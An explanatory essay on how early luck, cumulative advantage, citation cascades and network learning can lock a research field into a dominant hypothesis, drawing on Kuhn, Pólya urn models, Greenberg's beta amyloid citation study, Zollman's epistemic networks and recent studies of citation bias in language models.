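# How popularity and funding can lock in a dominant hypothesis in young research fields

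## What does it mean for a hypothesis to be locked in?

A hypothesis is locked in when a research field keeps to it because switching to another is difficult or unrewarded, even when the evidence would justify pursuing rivals. This differs from warranted consensus, which is agreement the field would have reached from the evidence whatever its early history, funders or fashions. The two look much the same from outside because in both cases most of the papers, grants and students go to one idea, and the few people working on something else struggle to get attention for their work.

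Lock-in is hardest to diagnose in young fields, which have no settled standards of proof. An approach can lead such a field because the evidence favours it, but also because a famous person took it up first, a foundation paid for it, or its results are easy to measure. Critics have accused early artificial intelligence, nutrition science and cosmology of lock-in, some more fairly than others. The same question arises for AI safety research (research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI), which is young enough that the answer could still change what people work on.

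### Fields without an agreed way to settle disputes

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the classic description of a young field in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a mature science has a paradigm, which is a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that its members accept as the model for further work. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field have no such model and do not yet share basic assumptions, methods or examples of good work.

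Kuhn's best example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another group thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, and could explain conduction well but had trouble with many cases of attraction and repulsion. The experimenters read each other's work but did not agree on which facts a theory had to explain, so a success with conduction did little to persuade someone who considered it a side issue. Kuhn found the same pattern in optics before Newton, where each writer started again from the foundations and chose supporting observations fairly freely.

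On Kuhn's account, such disputes usually end when one of the schools wins. The fluid theorists tried to bottle their fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win over the other schools, although his theory still could not fully account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn thought this was normal, because a paradigm has to seem better than its competitors but never explains every fact. Unexplained results alone are therefore poor evidence that a hypothesis is locked in. It is also hard to infer from a lack of dissent that a consensus is warranted, because the profession stops reading people who cling to the older views.

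The electrical case also shows the difference between a hypothesis and a framing. After Franklin's victory, electricians argued about whether there was one electrical fluid or two. These rival hypotheses were specific enough for people to ask what experiment would separate them, though they concluded that none could. The idea that electricity is a fluid, and that conduction is therefore the thing to study, was a framing, a way of stating the problem that determines which questions, methods and results count. A framing is harder to dislodge than a hypothesis because it shapes the tests that researchers use.

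Working on an idea is also different from believing it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, takes this distinction from the philosopher Larry Laudan and illustrates it with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of drift anyway. Kitcher argues that geology was better off for it, even if most geologists were right to disbelieve the theory given what they knew. Lock-in is mainly about which hypotheses researchers work on, so a field can have good reasons for believing its leading hypothesis and still be locked in if nobody is able to work on another.

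### How an early accident can last

Economists call a process path dependent when events long past, some of them pure chance, shape its eventual outcome. Paul David introduced that definition in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), an essay on the typewriter keyboard. The simplest mathematical example, an urn model, is older.

An urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give. Drawing no reds, one, two or three in three draws each has probability 1/4, and the possible numbers of reds remain equally likely after every later draw.

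Meanwhile, each draw changes the red share less, so the share settles down. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the theorem that in this process, called Pólya's urn, the share converges to a limit that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorem also implies that red has a 3/4 chance of ending with the majority if the first draw is red, and a 15/16 chance if the first three are. Someone who saw only the finished urn, steady at 90% red, might well look for something special about red to explain its majority, even though chance produced it.

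How far one colour comes to dominate depends on the strength of the feedback. In the plain urn, only one run in five ends with either colour above 90%, and neither colour takes over completely. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes what happens when the chance of drawing a colour depends on its count in some other way. If the chance is proportional to the square of the count, a two-to-one lead gives odds of four to one, and after some point only one colour is ever drawn. If it is proportional to the square root, the shares even out.

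A little support for a rival can also undo an early lead, but the time this takes depends heavily on the amount of support. Pemantle discusses a variant in which each draw also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the shares still converge to one half. However, under the model's rule, halving a typical gap requires multiplying the number of draws by about 2 to the power 500. If the undrawn colour gets one in ten of the new balls, the factor is 32.

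Unlike experiments, which favour some hypotheses over others, the urn model includes no evidence that one colour is better. Mathematicians can add merit to the model by letting some colours bring in more new balls per draw on average. Sariev, Fortini and Petrone (2021) proved in *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* that the colours with the highest average then take over in the long run. Applied to science, this means that early luck lasts only where rewards don't follow merit, or where a hypothesis attracts new support faster than in proportion to its popularity.

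The economist Brian Arthur described a mechanism for lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* sets out the numbers. Half of the adopters prefer technology A, which is initially worth 10 to them, against 8 for B, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the people who prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on. The same is true for B. Adopters arrive in random order, so the lead changes like the running score in a series of coin tosses. One technology is certain to gain a lead of more than 20 eventually, after about 440 arrivals on average.

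Neither technology is better for everyone in that version. In a second version, A starts at 10 and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first adopter sensibly picks A, because it is worth 10 and B only 4. Each adoption of A widens the gap, so later adopters also make the sensible choice by picking A, and nobody adopts B.

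Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), covers the opposite case, in which a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. Adopters then split between the two options, and the effects of chance events average out. In research, popularity plausibly has both effects. Shared tools, trained students and reviewers who understand the approach make a popular idea more rewarding to work on, while crowding and the exhaustion of easy problems make it less so.

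The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can see a bad outcome coming and act on it. The owner of technology B, for example, could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that this takes foresight, which is scarcest when a technology is new. The remedy looks even weaker in research, because nobody owns a hypothesis in a way that would repay such an investment. Their other objection, that an accidental early lead does not establish that anything better was available, applies better to research. David had argued that the QWERTY keyboard shut out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the large claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most.

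*Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Sterman and Wittenberg, 1993) applies the idea to science with a computer simulation of Kuhn's theory. Simulated paradigms compete for members, and each has a built-in explanatory power that determines how fast its puzzles get harder as researchers solve them. Whether a paradigm became dominant depended largely on the circumstances at its birth and was only weakly related to its explanatory power. Among the paradigms that survived their early phase, however, the more powerful ones lasted longer. Because the modellers wrote the self-reinforcing loops into the program, the results are evidence about what Kuhn's mechanisms imply, not about real fields.

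### The case for concentration

Concentration is not necessarily a mistake, and Kuhn thought science needed it to progress. Once researchers studying electricity no longer had to defend their foundations, they could build special equipment and study selected effects in far more detail. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon in support: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Even a wrong paradigm gives researchers expectations precise enough that they can see when one fails.

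But standard procedures can also hide unexpected results. In a later chapter, *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn describes how Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested the gas we now call oxygen. Both used the usual test for the goodness of air, mixing two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide. The residue was close to the figure for ordinary air, so both took the gas for a form of air. The difference showed only when Priestley later tried other proportions. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue more generally that researchers need shared methods and data to trust one another's results, but that sharing them makes their confirmations less independent. Researchers can then put more confidence in their agreement than it warrants.

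How should a community divide its people, then? Kitcher considers N researchers and two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. With n people on it, a method succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance given unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra hands. On the simplifying assumption that the two methods cannot both work, the best number to put on the stronger one is

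n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

so long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. Otherwise everybody should use the stronger method.

With 100 researchers, k = 0.05, and two methods whose ultimate chances of success are 60% and 30%, the community succeeds with probability 0.60 if everyone chooses the first method because it is better. The best split, 57 to 43, raises that probability to 0.83, even though 43 people are then working on a method everyone agrees is inferior. In a field of ten researchers, all ten should work on the first method. Concentrating on one method may therefore be right for a very small field but can become a mistake as the field grows.

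Ambition can help spread researchers across methods. Suppose that the discoverer wins a prize and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some people will then leave the crowded method for the emptier one. In this example they settle at 72 to 28, with an 81% chance of success. But Kitcher also found that researchers can get stuck on one method. Suppose a method yields almost nothing until a critical mass of people work on it, and needs 30 people to reach its full potential. If all 100 people use the first method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves, although a split with at least 30 on each method would raise the community's chance of success from 60% to 90%. If eight people switched together, each would have about a 0.66% chance, so a laboratory can gain by switching even when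 an individual can't.

This is hard to apply to a young field because nobody knows p₁, p₂ or k. Kitcher defends the numbers as an idealisation of researchers' rough sense that an approach has too many or too few people. They still suggest how the two cases fit together: a field can gain from transient diversity, which means pursuing several approaches long enough to test them before agreeing on one.

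### Telling the two apart

Critics of path dependence use a stricter definition. An article on FindLaw, a legal reference site, reserves "lock-in" for cases in which a superior alternative exists, people know of it, and switching would not cost much. Hardly any research field could meet that standard, because the purpose of the research is to find out whether the alternative is superior. The looser definition requires only that a rival hypothesis deserved more work than it got, which historical evidence can sometimes show.

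1. Was there a serious rival? It needed some evidence or a workable research programme at the time. One that looks good only in hindsight doesn't count.
2. Did dominance come before or after strong evidence? A lead that came first needs some other explanation, such as money or prestige, even if the hypothesis later proved correct.
3. Did researchers ignore contrary results, or did funders starve the people producing them? Losing an argument in print is different from never getting the money to make it.
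4. Did the field move when decisive evidence came? A quick change of mind counts against lock-in, at least in its severe form.

European chemistry does well on the fourth check. By Kitcher's account, nearly every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory (that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston) in 1774, and by 1804 the field had abandoned it. This check is the easiest to misuse, because a field that has given rival hypotheses too little support may never produce the decisive evidence. A long period without a serious challenge can occur whether or not the hypothesis is locked in, so the judgment then has to rest on the first three checks.

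## How can a claim gain authority through citation alone?

The colours in an urn model carry no evidence, but researchers usually have some evidence about the hypotheses they choose between. They also see what other researchers have chosen, and giving that some weight is often sensible because nobody can check everything personally. However, the more people rely on earlier choices, the less others can learn from theirs. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and disregard their own evidence, so later researchers learn nothing from what they chose.

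### Copying by sensible people

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a cascade can start even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in. In their simplest model, people take turns adopting or rejecting something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, and can see what everyone before them chose but not why. Suppose the choice is whether to work on a hypothesis, and signals are right two times in three.

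The first researcher follows her signal. The second can infer that signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose both of them adopt the hypothesis. If it is good, the chance of this is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, because the second researcher adopts when his signal is favourable and half the time when it isn't. If it is bad, the chance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. A third researcher who sees two adoptions therefore starts with odds of 5 to 2 that the hypothesis is good. An unfavourable signal halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favour the hypothesis, so she adopts whatever her signal is. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from her choice, faces the same odds of 5 to 2, and adopts too, as does everyone after that.

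Two rejections in a row start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, so the next two researchers start afresh. When the hypothesis is good, each pair has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct cascade, a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of starting neither. Wrong cascades therefore make up 2/7 of all cascades, or about 29%.

That is hardly better than the 33% error rate of a researcher who relies only on her own signal. Yet if 100 researchers pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand. The group has enough evidence to find the truth, but a cascade almost always starts within the first ten people, and after that, later researchers' evidence stays private. Even if each signal is right four times in five, one cascade in seven is still wrong.

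Cascades in this model are also easy to break. The odds stay at 5 to 2 however many people join, because the later choices add no information. If someone published a single unfavourable signal, the odds would fall to 5 to 4, and the next researcher with an unfavourable signal of her own would leave the cascade. A pure cascade is therefore a poor model of lock-in, unless something stops contrary evidence from reaching people. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see each other's signals as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary signals would reverse the group's choice. Scientists publish their evidence, so in principle this could happen in science, but in practice it depends on whether they read the evidence or only other people's conclusions from it.

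### Beta amyloid in muscle

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established, and many authors seem to have relied on the conclusions of earlier papers.

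Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers for statements about whether beta amyloid and two related molecules were abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He found such statements in 242 papers and collected the 675 citations attached to them. He then classified each paper by whether it contained relevant experimental data, and each citation by whether it supported the claim. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

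Citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim, was clear. Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. The four papers did not report how many fibres were affected, and their tests could not reliably tell beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

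Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three were from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten, although nobody published a rebuttal of the other six.

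Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean the growth of a claim's support through citations to papers that contain no data on it. In this case, most of the amplification went through reviews. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, and the number of citation paths (chains leading from paper to paper) rose 777-fold, to 220,553. The rise in paths is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single new citation of a well-connected review adds every path that leads out of that review. But 95% of the paths went through four reviews by one research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. No review mentioned the contrary data, so a reader who started from the reviews had little chance of finding them.

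Authors also created facts by citing papers for claims those papers did not contain, which Greenberg calls invention. One example is the idea that beta amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other damage. An early paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it but stated as fact that they come first. Of the 37 citations for this idea, nine led to papers with no statement about timing. Three papers cited contrary data as confirmation. The study they cited had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of its five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two.

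Greenberg then used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. The agency released nine, and he found citation bias or invention in eight. Of their 23 citations to papers with data, 20 went to supportive papers, two misrepresented the cited paper's findings, and only one acknowledged contrary evidence. One applicant justified a focus on beta amyloid by stating that it accumulates early, although the cited papers had presented this only as a hypothesis or as likely. Greenberg argues that applicants have an incentive to do this because funders want a strong hypothesis based on the existing literature.

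A study of one disputed claim can prove that such distortions occur in a peer-reviewed literature and reach funded proposals, but not how common they are. Greenberg picked the claim because it mattered for patients and many people accepted it, and he had no second claim for comparison. He also didn't test whether it was true, and authors can cite a true claim in a biased way. He simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also cited the contrary papers available at the time, and five of the six contrary papers gained authority by his measure. But that is roughly what one would expect from adding so many citations to them.

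It is also unclear whether this was an information cascade, and Greenberg says only that it possibly was. Many authors may not have known about the contrary data. But ignorance can't explain why the laboratory behind the supportive papers never cited one of its own contrary papers, when it cited other data papers on the subject 104 times. "Citation cascade" is a safer term, because it means only that a claim's authority grew through repeated citation without matching growth in evidence. Other researchers have studied citations in research on dietary fat and salt, where the disputed claims were relevant to public health advice.

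### Why early citations attract more

Citations can pile up unevenly even if nobody has a claim to defend. One reason is cumulative advantage, in which early success in attracting attention or money raises the chance of later success. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), arguing that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, roughly that whoever has will receive more.

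Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model in *A general theory of bibliometric and other cumulative advantage processes* (1976). In his model, a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has plus one, so a paper with nine citations is ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none. The model resembles Pólya's urn, except that each new paper adds a new colour, and it gives older papers a large advantage. If each paper cites ten others, then by the time the field has 10,000 papers, its 100th paper will have about 65 citations on average and its 5,000th fewer than one, even though the model treats all papers as equally good.

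Real citation counts are very unequal too, but this is weak evidence for the model because better papers would attract more citations anyway. Grants are similarly ambiguous, since past winners may keep winning on merit. Separating luck from merit would require rerunning history several times to see whether the same papers became the most cited.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned visitors either to a group that saw nothing about other people's choices or to one of eight separate "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started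 with all download counts at zero, so what happened in one could have happened in any of the others.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, which didn't have this information, and the winners differed from world to world. One song ranked 26th in the independent group, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Inequality and unpredictability both grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity. Merit still mattered, as the songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere and the worst ones rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

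It is uncertain how far this applies to science. Scientists have stronger reasons to get the answer right than people browsing for music, and they can run experiments that settle the question. But checking a hypothesis takes far longer than playing a song, so scientists may depend more on other people's opinions.

### Large fields and their most cited papers

In Price's model, new papers can gain citations gradually. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this gradual rise stops when a field publishes too many papers. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones they already know, which pushes authors to cite the famous ones. New ideas that arrive together also compete for attention, so none spreads through the whole field.

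They tested this on Web of Science, a citation database, using about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations. Their method was to compare years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern clearly:

| Papers published that year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
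|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The list of leading papers also changed less in large fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it published 100,000. (A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same.) In the smaller fields, a paper that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to do so, as one would expect if readers gradually found it through other people's references. In the largest fields, the few papers that reached the top 0.1% took less than a year.

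Chu and Evans also measured disruption, counting a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing its references. The share of disruptive papers fell from 49% in fields of 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields of 100,000. This result is harder to interpret because a paper with a long reference list tends to score lower, since later authors have more chances to cite something on the list.

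The main objection to all these results is that large fields are usually also old. A field might grow because it has found a good set of core papers, and keep citing them for the same reason. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, accept that they cannot rule this out directly. When they allowed for the calendar year and for fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The headline figures imply an increase of nearly 0.25, so more than half of the contrast between small and large fields probably comes from something other than size. Chu and Evans have better evidence against the idea that newer generations cite differently. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top 0.1%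 paper when the field was ten times larger.

Some earlier evidence points the other way. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that citations had become less concentrated in the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences, and that a growing share of papers received at least one. It disputed an earlier argument by Evans that online publishing was narrowing science. Its findings are compatible with the comparison of fields of different sizes, because they describe whole disciplines over time, but they are a reason to doubt any general claim that science is narrowing.

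Even a frozen list of top papers would not prove that a hypothesis was locked in. The most cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure how much protein is in a sample. Citing it does not commit researchers to any hypothesis, and Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call the field stagnant. Disputes between hypotheses may also occur in subfields too small for the database to distinguish. Most young fields are small, and the small fields in these data had the most turnover, so this mechanism is a concern mainly for a young field that grows very fast before researchers have tested its leading ideas.

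### Citation by language models

Many researchers now ask language models to find or suggest papers, so a bias shared by a few popular models could affect thousands of reference lists at once. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which Algaba and colleagues found that models strongly favoured highly cited papers when generating reference lists.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors more exactly. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing, removed one citing sentence at a time, and asked six models to fill each gap with the same number of real papers. The conference papers were all newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The papers the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors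 chose for the same kind of citation. The gap was much smaller when the citation criticised or contrasted with the cited work, and in those cases two models chose less cited papers than people did.

The models' citations were also less critical. About 19% of the human citations contrasted with or disputed the cited work, compared with 11 to 17% of the models'. When the human citation was critical, the models' version was critical only 35 to 51% of the time. This is a milder form of what happened with beta amyloid, where contrary papers dropped out of the discussion, but it can happen even when no author has a claim to protect.

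These figures come from models answering from memory, whereas many research tools now search the literature first. Liu and colleagues gave one model web search and found that its tone hardly changed, but they did not check whether the popularity of its references changed. They also had to drop the references they could not match to a database, which were about a fifth to three fifths of each model's output. If models are more likely to make up references when citing obscure work, the remaining references will make the models' choices look more popular than they were.

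*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a gap that looks even larger. Among the confirmed references from ten models, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for their fields. But people also favor highly cited papers. In Liu and colleagues' data, the papers that human authors cited averaged between 322 and 670 citations, depending on the purpose of the citation. Comparing the models' references with the typical paper in a field therefore exaggerates how much bias the models add, though the two studies cover different fields.

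AI models can concentrate citations on a few papers without knowing which papers are popular. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 on one machine learning technique, and let them cite at most ten from each set. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but the researchers hid the citation counts and replaced the authors' names. The 12 most chosen papers received 23 to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from three companies chose much the same papers, mostly ones on core methods and theory. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

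Eight human experts showed no such shared preference, although one of them did most of the work. The models' preference might come from citation patterns learned in training, or from a common idea of what an important paper looks like. Either way, a recommendation shared by several models should count for much less than one shared by several independent readers. As in a cascade, the agreement is not independent, but here the models agree because they are alike rather than because they copy one another.

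Literature search tools may have different biases. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested five of them on 102 known articles about the Spanish plume, a European weather pattern. The tools found recent articles more often than older ones, and without access to university subscriptions, none found more than half of the articles. On such a topic, whether a tool can open a paper may matter more than how famous the paper is. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, put the same ten questions to one research assistant twice, a few days apart, and got noticeably different reference lists. This variation makes searches harder to reproduce, but it also keeps the tool from sending everyone to the same papers.

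Human reference lists are not a neutral standard either. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) found that about 5% of human authors' citations went to their own or their co-authors' work, compared with about 2% for the best AI rankings. In the beta amyloid literature, nearly all citation paths ran through one group's reviews, so a tool that relied less on authors' own circles could have helped readers find the contrary data. But it might still do harm if it favored famous papers.

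None of these studies follows the full loop, from a tool's suggestion to a published citation and then into the next model's training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proved in a simple model that a similar loop can entrench a false belief if people treat a language model as an independent source when it has learned from them. The effect on citations could be measured. The developer of Asta, the assistant that gave different answers to the same questions, publishes counts of the papers Asta cites, drawn from 113,000 queries. Researchers could check whether those papers later gain more citations than similar papers it did not cite.

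## When do researchers who learn from one another settle too early?

Cascades happen because people see what others chose but not why. Researchers who share all their evidence avoid that problem, but they can still give up on a good method too early. They learn about a method mainly by using it, so if a few bad results put everybody off, nobody will produce the results that would reveal the mistake.

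### Two methods and some bad luck

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled how people learn from one another in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied their model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Researchers choose between two methods, like a gambler choosing between two slot machines, which is why economists call this a two-armed bandit problem. Method A is familiar, and everyone knows that it succeeds half the time. Method B is new and succeeds either slightly more often or slightly less. Each researcher starts with some probability that B is better, and uses B if that probability is above 50% and A otherwise. After each round, they all update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, using their own results with B and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, since results with A provide no evidence about B.

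Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the chance that method B is better than method A at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try B. Suppose B is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if B is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. Two disappointing results reduce them to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. The other three researchers' estimates fall to 18%, 30% and 32%. All four now use A, so they get no more evidence about B and never return to the better method. If B is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

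All four researchers reasoned correctly. But if the most optimistic one had not heard about her colleague's result, her own result would have lowered her probability only to 56%, and she would have tried B again. A good result in that round, which has a 60% chance, would have raised it back to 66%.

In this model, a community can wrongly abandon the new method, B, for the familiar one, but it can't wrongly stay with B forever. If B is worse, the people using it keep getting evidence about it and eventually give it up.

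Zollman then simulated larger groups in which B was better, with 10,000 runs for each. He compared a cycle, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. The cycle settled on B more often, but when the complete network settled on B, it did so much faster. A wheel, which is a cycle with extra connections for one member, fell between the two in both success rate and speed. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the proportion of possible connections that existed predicted success better than any other common network measure, and networks with fewer connections tended to succeed more often.

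Sparse networks are more reliable because an unlucky result reaches fewer people. When B gave disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one person was still using B, the chance that nobody would use it in the next round was almost three times as high in the complete network. A sparse network keeps some people working on B for longer, an effect called transient diversity, but it also slows the spread of good results about B.

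The usual historical example of researchers settling too early is the study of stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and for the next two decades few people worked on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the bacterium involved poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for establishing that bacteria are the main cause. However, philosophers dispute how important the 1954 study was, and good examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

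### How hard does the problem have to be?

In Zollman's simulations, B succeeded 50.1% of the time, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who tries B 1,000 times will typically see a success rate about 1.6 percentage points away from the true one, which is 16 times B's advantage. As a rule of thumb, if B's success rate is 0.5 + d, it takes about 1/d² trials for its advantage to be twice the typical random error. This is a million trials for a success rate of 50.1%, 10,000 for 51% and 100 for 60%.

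Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sparse networks often disappeared. Zollman had thought that the size of B's advantage didn't affect how the networks ranked. But with ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, raising B's success rate to 51% cut the cycle's lead over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above there was no difference. The lead was larger when each researcher ran fewer trials per round, because small samples are misleading more often.

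Larger groups also had little to gain from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network settled on B in 99.1% of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few fields would accept that delay for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that advising researchers to cut connections would be strange, because sparse networks help when good data are scarce, which is when ignoring a colleague's data seems most wasteful. Researchers could instead keep trying both methods, or demand more data before giving up on one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise found that cutting connections is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early. In a related family of models, *Information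 Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) shows that a denser network can help or hurt even fully rational people, depending on what information they receive.

Young fields usually meet some of the conditions for settling too early, since they tend to have few researchers and little data and are often small enough for everyone to know what everyone else is finding. It is harder to judge how close their rival methods are in success rate. If a field completes 100 comparable projects a year with a new method, it can distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 50% within about a year, but it would need about a century to distinguish 51% from 50%.

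A difference of one percentage point may matter in a young field, because an approach that starts out hardly better than its rival, or even worse, may become much better after years of work. The model can't represent this improvement because its success rates are fixed. It also treats every project as a clear success or failure, whereas researchers in a young field often disagree about whether a project succeeded. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models. The safest conclusion is that early bad luck could lead a young field to abandon a good approach, particularly if its first results are close to its rival's.

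### When researchers also want to agree

The researchers in Zollman's model care only about which method works better, but real ones may also pay a price for disagreeing with their colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this price to a version of the model in which people start out unsure about both methods. They calculated the appeal of A to each researcher as

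appeal of A = expected success rate of A + k(a − b)

where a and b are the numbers of her neighbours who used A and B in the last round, and k is the strength of her wish to conform. The appeal of B is the same with the letters swapped.

Suppose k is 0.1, and a researcher has three neighbours who use A and two who use B. She knows that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%. A is still worth 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 to her, and B is worth 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so she uses A.

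Weatherall and O'Connor simulated randomly connected groups of ten with these success rates. When the wish to conform was negligible, everyone ended up using B in 96% of runs. When k was 0.1, this happened in only 55% of runs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Groups did worse when they had more methods to choose from. With five methods, one of them better than the rest, and k at 0.5, groups settled on the better one 19% of the time, about as often as by chance. Without conformity, they did so more than 88% of the time.

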